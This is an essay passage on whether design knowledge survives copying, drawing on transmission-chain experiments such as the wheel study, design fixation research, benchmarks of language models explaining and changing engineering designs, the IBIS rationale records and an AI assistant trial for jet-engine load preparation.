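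The same reasoning would treat an old feature of an engineering design as evidence that somebody wanted it. Suppose ten designers in turn have revised a bracket to reduce its cost, and it still has an unexplained rib. If designers remove a useless rib in half of revisions, its survival is as informative as the vase's after ten crossings. But Eckert and colleagues found that engineers often keep features they do not understand. If designers remove a useless rib in only 5% of revisions, the chance that it survives all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the rib was initially as likely to be useful as useless, and designers always keep a useful rib, its survival raises the probability that it is useful from 50% to only 63%. A company could estimate the removal rate by comparing old versions of its drawings, but not by examining the finished bracket.

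## Experiments on copying and explaining designs, with people and language models

A designer who keeps a rib because they are afraid to remove it is copying without understanding. Researchers have tested in the laboratory how well a design survives this kind of copying. Others have begun to test whether language models can supply the missing reasons for such features.

### A wheel that got faster

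In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, and each spoke had a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub, because closer weights make it easier to spin, and on how high its centre of mass starts, because a high start gives it a push at the beginning.

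The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* calls this method a linear transmission chain, in which each person stands for a generation. After the five tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which would be faster. The table gives averages for 14 chains.

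| | First student | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the last try | 123.6 m per hour | 145.7 m per hour |
| Time to cover the track | 29 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Understanding, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The maximum possible speed was about 154 m per hour, so the chains achieved nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement, while understanding did not change much.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 got one that covered both the spin and the centre of mass. Another 32 got one that covered only one of these factors, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students whose theory covered one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other, apparently because they tried only the kinds of wheel the theory recommended.

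The experiment supports the transmission proposition under very favourable conditions. The positions of the weights were visible, they fully determined the speed, and a student learned the result within half a minute. Protections against rare hazards give no such feedback. Suppose one position of a weight also prevented a breakage that otherwise happens in one run out of 1,000. The 25 runs in a chain would have only a 2.5% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵) of including a breakage, so students could move the weight without noticing any harm.

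### The dispute over the students' understanding

The French psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues questioned the test of understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their account of the dispute, they explain that students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", and that "no difference" was always wrong. Students who assumed that the three answers were equally common would have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time and lost those points. If they did, a score of 4.6 means they were right on 4.6 of the roughly 6.7 questions where they chose a wheel, or 69%.

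This would make the scores too low, but it would affect every generation alike. It would make a rise in understanding look about a third smaller without hiding it completely. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest improvement. The estimated change from one student to the next was −0.04 points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25, and the upper end of that interval would add up to one point over the four steps in a chain.

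Osiurak's group rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one and wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, without the "no difference" option. They also added a control group that never handled the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. That does not show that understanding caused the improvement, because later students also had better wheels to learn from.

The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. Derex and Boyd have since replied that they never denied that reasoning plays a role, and claimed only that a technology's improvement need not depend on how well individuals understand it. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who took no part in the study, points out that the students avoided changes that made the wheel worse in both respects, so they were not tinkering at random.

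A later chain experiment, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, supports the view that people rebuild a design by reasoning about it, and so converge on good solutions, rather than copying it blindly. If so, unwritten protections are more likely to be lost than the wheel experiment implies. Someone who rebuilds a design from its apparent purpose has no reason to include a feature they don't understand, whereas blind copying would preserve it.

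### Bow makers and copied faults

Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) studied a technology with a much longer history, the bows of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs in their bows but not others, so the bows, like the wheels, did not depend on makers who could explain every part.

People's explanations are only a rough guide to what they know. *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill* compared what 43 Tsimane' people in Bolivia knew about making an arrow or a bag with how well they made one, and found no association. A study this small could easily miss a moderate link. But a bow maker who answers a question about a trade-off wrongly may still judge it correctly by the feel of the wood, as Vincenti's riveters judged the right pressure by feel.

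Copying also passes on mistakes. Jansson and Smith (1991) asked engineers for new designs and showed some of them a flawed example first. Those who had seen the example reproduced its flaws, even when they were told to avoid them. Jansson and Smith called this "design fixation". One task was to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw, and people who had seen a cup with a straw still tended to draw one.

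Nobody in that experiment built the cups and tested them for spills. In the wheel chains, however, a bad arrangement showed up in the next speed reading, and the following student could drop it. Copying alone passes on protections and faults alike. Telling them apart requires either a test that exposes the fault or a person who knows what the feature is for.

### Asking language models why a feature is there

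A language model is trained on far more engineering text than any one designer has read, so it might identify a purpose that the drawing omits. Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, tested this with 20 questions about product design. They showed the models how the functions of a product or process fitted together, and the models had to infer its purpose or the reasons behind it.

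The researchers tested four models. Three ran on their own computers: Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, each with about 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4o, ran in the cloud. A wrong answer scored 0, a partly correct answer at the level of a junior engineer scored 0.5, and a complete answer at the level of a senior engineer scored 1.

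| Task | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 version | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the product's purpose | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Judge whether a system suits a use | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weigh trade-offs | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Explain a design choice | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Reject an absurd design | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The local models explained design choices about as well as junior engineers, and GPT-4o came close to the senior level. However, Heesch and colleagues found that the explanations often lacked depth, because the models usually followed the surface logic but seldom explained why a function was placed where it was.

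The researchers scored strictly, asking each question several times and counting only the worst answer, because an engineer has to rely on every answer. A model that answers a question well 80% of the time would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of answering it well three times in a row. The test was also small. Every score is a multiple of an eighth, which fits four questions per task, so GPT-4o's lead of 0.25 over Qwen2.5 in explaining choices is one point on those four questions.

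The models did worst at rejecting absurd designs, some of which had excessive features such as an overpowered motor. Whether a large motor is absurd depends on facts outside the design. It wastes money on a conveyor that carries empty boxes, but may be a useful margin on one that has to restart after a jam. A model that learns to reject every surplus would also reject sound designs and recommend removing protections.

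All four models are now obsolete, so their scores are little evidence of what current models can do. At the time, the researchers advised using language models only for normal operation and not for analyzing failures, which is where anyone looking for unwritten protections would want help.

### Checking a proposed change

An engineer who wants to simplify a design needs to know what the change will break. *ENGINTERVENE* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this directly. Its 3,229 questions, which include pictures, come from seven fields of engineering, and 240 of them concern changes to a design. For each of these, a model has to choose, judge or propose a change, or put several in order of priority.

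The test counts a change as valid only if it achieves its goal and all the required conditions still hold afterwards. For example, if someone moves a cable to the other side of a bracket to stop it chafing, the filter behind the bracket must still be easy to remove. The researchers divided the marking criteria for most answers into four kinds.

- Goal: the answer recognises that the new route stops the chafing.
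- Mechanism: it explains that the cable no longer touches the moving edge.
- Protection: it confirms that the filter still comes out.
- Regression: it checks for new dangers and notices that the cable now runs beside a hot exhaust.

For each kind of criterion, the table gives the average percentage that the models met, counting only the questions that contained that kind. The last column gives the share of all 240 answers that met every requirement without a serious error. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

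| Model | Goal | Mechanism | Protection | Regression | Fully valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43 | 25 | 67 | 30 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 31 | 64 | 29 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 47 | 70 | 32 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55 | 53 | 68 | 51 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60 | 51 | 78 | 43 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 58 | 75 | 60 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 64 | 76 | 52 | 31 |

Models were much better at keeping the conditions that mattered than at looking for new risks. Within the Qwen3.5 family, a model almost seven times larger than another explained mechanisms nearly twice as well but was hardly better at checking for new risks. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model the same size as the largest Qwen3.5, did much better, so training may matter more here than size.

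The figures for new risks are based on only 46 questions. One question is worth 2.2 percentage points, which is also the difference between the lowest and highest Qwen3.5 scores. If a model's true rate is 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/46), or about 7 points, so a moderate benefit from model size could go undetected. None of the questions concerns aerospace, building services or compact electronics.

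The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, gave a fully valid answer less than a third of the time. Of its answers that achieved the goal, 71 were also marked on conditions they had to protect, and 25 of those failed to protect them all. In an office, these would be the most dangerous answers, because the proposed change does solve the problem the engineer asked about.

The protection scores also overstate the models' ability, because the question usually states the condition. Zhang and colleagues removed the pictures and asked five models the same questions again. The models' average score for recognising parts and functions fell from 58% to 38%, but their average for design changes fell only from 50% to 47%. If a question says "the filter must remain easy to remove", a model can answer correctly by using that sentence. Without the sentence, as with an unwritten protection, the model would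 have to think of the filter unprompted. The regression questions are closer to that situation, and the best score on them was 60%.

Even these hazards were already documented, because the researchers drew the questions from examinations, textbooks, manuals and similar documents. Listing side effects is hard for people too. Independent reviewers audited the 240 questions about design changes, and the most common fault, found in 15 of them, was an incomplete list of the new problems that could make a change invalid. The reviewers could find this fault only where they thought of a problem that the question's writer had missed.

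A harder test would use protections that engineers discovered after a model's training data ended. A present-day model's warning about thin joists in a fire may come from descriptions of UL's furnace tests in its training data. The same warning would be stronger evidence of inferring the danger if the model had been trained only on texts written before anyone raised it.

In a small copying experiment in the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained three smaller models on the test's reference answers, then tried them on other questions. All three got better at recognising parts, by 3 to 5 points, and worse at judging design changes, by 5 to 12 points. The researchers caution that this result comes from one method of training. But it resembles the result for the models that learned to draw bicycle frames, which learned how a good example looks more easily than what made it good.

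### Writing down the arguments

If neither copying nor guessing reliably recovers a reason, the obvious remedy is to record it when someone makes the decision. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which stores a design discussion in three parts. An issue is a question that the designers have to settle, a position is a possible answer, and arguments support or oppose each position. For a pipe bracket, the record might look like this:

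- Issue: how thick should the bracket be?
- First position: 4 mm. Argument for: it carries the pipe and saves weight. Argument against: fitters will stand on it.
- Second position: 6 mm. Argument for: it carries a fitter as well. Argument against: it costs more.
- Decision: 6 mm.

The drawing would show only "6 mm". Someone who later wants a lighter bracket could learn from the record that 4 mm is safe once the fitters have a platform to stand on. The record also includes the rejected option, which a copy of the finished bracket can't show.

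Engineers seldom kept such records up, even though the records could save time overall. Suppose a project involves 2,000 decisions and each takes ten minutes to record. Recording them all takes 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. If ten of the records each save somebody 100 hours years later, the company saves 1,000 hours, three times what it spent. Designers probably neglected the records because they had to write them as a deadline approached, the benefit went to another team, and nobody could tell in advance which records would matter. Sorting a discussion into issues and positions also interrupted it.

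People can overlook or fail to use knowledge even when the record is complete. Ariane's project documents were so voluminous that outside reviewers missed a known assumption, and many companies that collect lessons learned do not reuse them well.

IBIS can also miss unwritten protections, because people record what they argue about, and a habit that nobody questions never becomes an issue. A builder who always used solid joists had no reason to discuss their thickness, so even a perfect record of his decisions would not have mentioned fire.

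### An assistant that reads the procedures

Language models could take over much of this clerical work. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) tried out an assistant at GKN Aerospace in Sweden, a jet engine parts maker that employs the first author. The assistant reads the company's written procedures, plans the steps and writes short programs, but leaves the engineering calculations to software the company has already verified. An engineer supervises and signs off the result.

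The trial concerned the turbine rear structure, a component of a jet engine. The engine's manufacturer had sent new loads, and the assistant had to prepare them for a strength analysis. The delivery differed from the previous one in four ways:

1. The file had a different format.
2. The loads were in imperial units instead of metric ones.
3. Some points on the structure had new names.
4. The manufacturer wanted all forces in one direction multiplied by 1.04.

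The first and third differences would make an ordinary script stop, but the other two could go unnoticed. If a program reads 10,000 pounds-force as 10,000 newtons, it understates the load by a factor of about 4.4. The assistant found all four differences before it proposed a plan. One engineer approved the plan and checked the result, while another, who had not used such a tool before, went through the task step by step. Both got the same correct output.

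The researchers then ran the task ten more times, and every run passed. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten passes is *p*¹⁰, which is below 5% when *p* is below 0.74. Ten passes therefore support a success rate of at least 74% on this one task, with 95% confidence. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues point out that showing a 99% rate with the same confidence would take 299 consecutive passes.

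The preparation for the trial was more informative than the score. While developing and testing the assistant, the team had to add steps that experienced engineers carried out but the written procedure left out. A newcomer might have asked a colleague, but the assistant had only the documents. Building it therefore put some tacit knowledge into writing, which helps a company that depends on a few experts. The researchers acknowledge that where knowledge is mostly tacit and missing from documents and tools, "the agent has nothing to read".

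Every session also leaves a log of the conversation, including the design intent and reasons that came up. The researchers propose using these logs to train later models. A company could also keep them as design records without taking any more of the engineer's time, which would remove the main objection to IBIS. However, the trial did not test whether anyone could find and use a reason in such a log years later.

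The log is also incomplete, because the engineer who delegated the whole task inspected the program and its output outside the conversation. Experience matters in that inspection, since an engineer may see that a load looks too small before he can say why. Unless he types his doubts into the conversation, the log will include the assistant's reasoning but not those doubts.

A log can also preserve an instruction without its reason. The assistant could multiply the forces by 1.04 without knowing what the correction was for. If the manufacturer later included the correction in its own figures but the old instruction stayed in the procedure, the assistant would apply it a second time and overstate the forces by 4%. That error is on the safe side, but applying a factor of 0.96 twice would understate the forces.

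Another risk is that a model will fill a gap in the record with a plausible guess. Suppose a company asks why an old tank has 6 mm plate, and the model answers that the extra thickness allows for rust. A later engineer may take this for a recorded reason, specify stainless steel and reduce the plate to 4 mm. If the thickness also kept the tank from denting when a forklift hit it, the guess does more harm than a blank would. The students in the wheel experiment who inherited a partial theory made a similar mistake when they stopped exploring the part it left out. Companies can reduce this risk by marking which reasons came from the people who made the decision and which a model supplied afterwards.

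Assistants may also weaken the knowledge they are supposed to capture. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues repeat a warning from other design researchers that engineers may lose tacit skills they used to develop through routine manual work. Converting loads by hand is tedious, but an engineer who does it looks at every load. The engineer who worked step by step did learn about the task as he went, but the trial had only two participants, so it cannot show whether most engineers would choose to work that way under a deadline.

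None of these systems can record a reason that nobody knew. The early laser builders could not have entered the top lead's inductance into IBIS or typed it into a conversation with an assistant. They could have recorded that the laser worked with short leads and that they had not tried longer ones. The next builder would then know what to test before changing the lead, even without knowing the reason.
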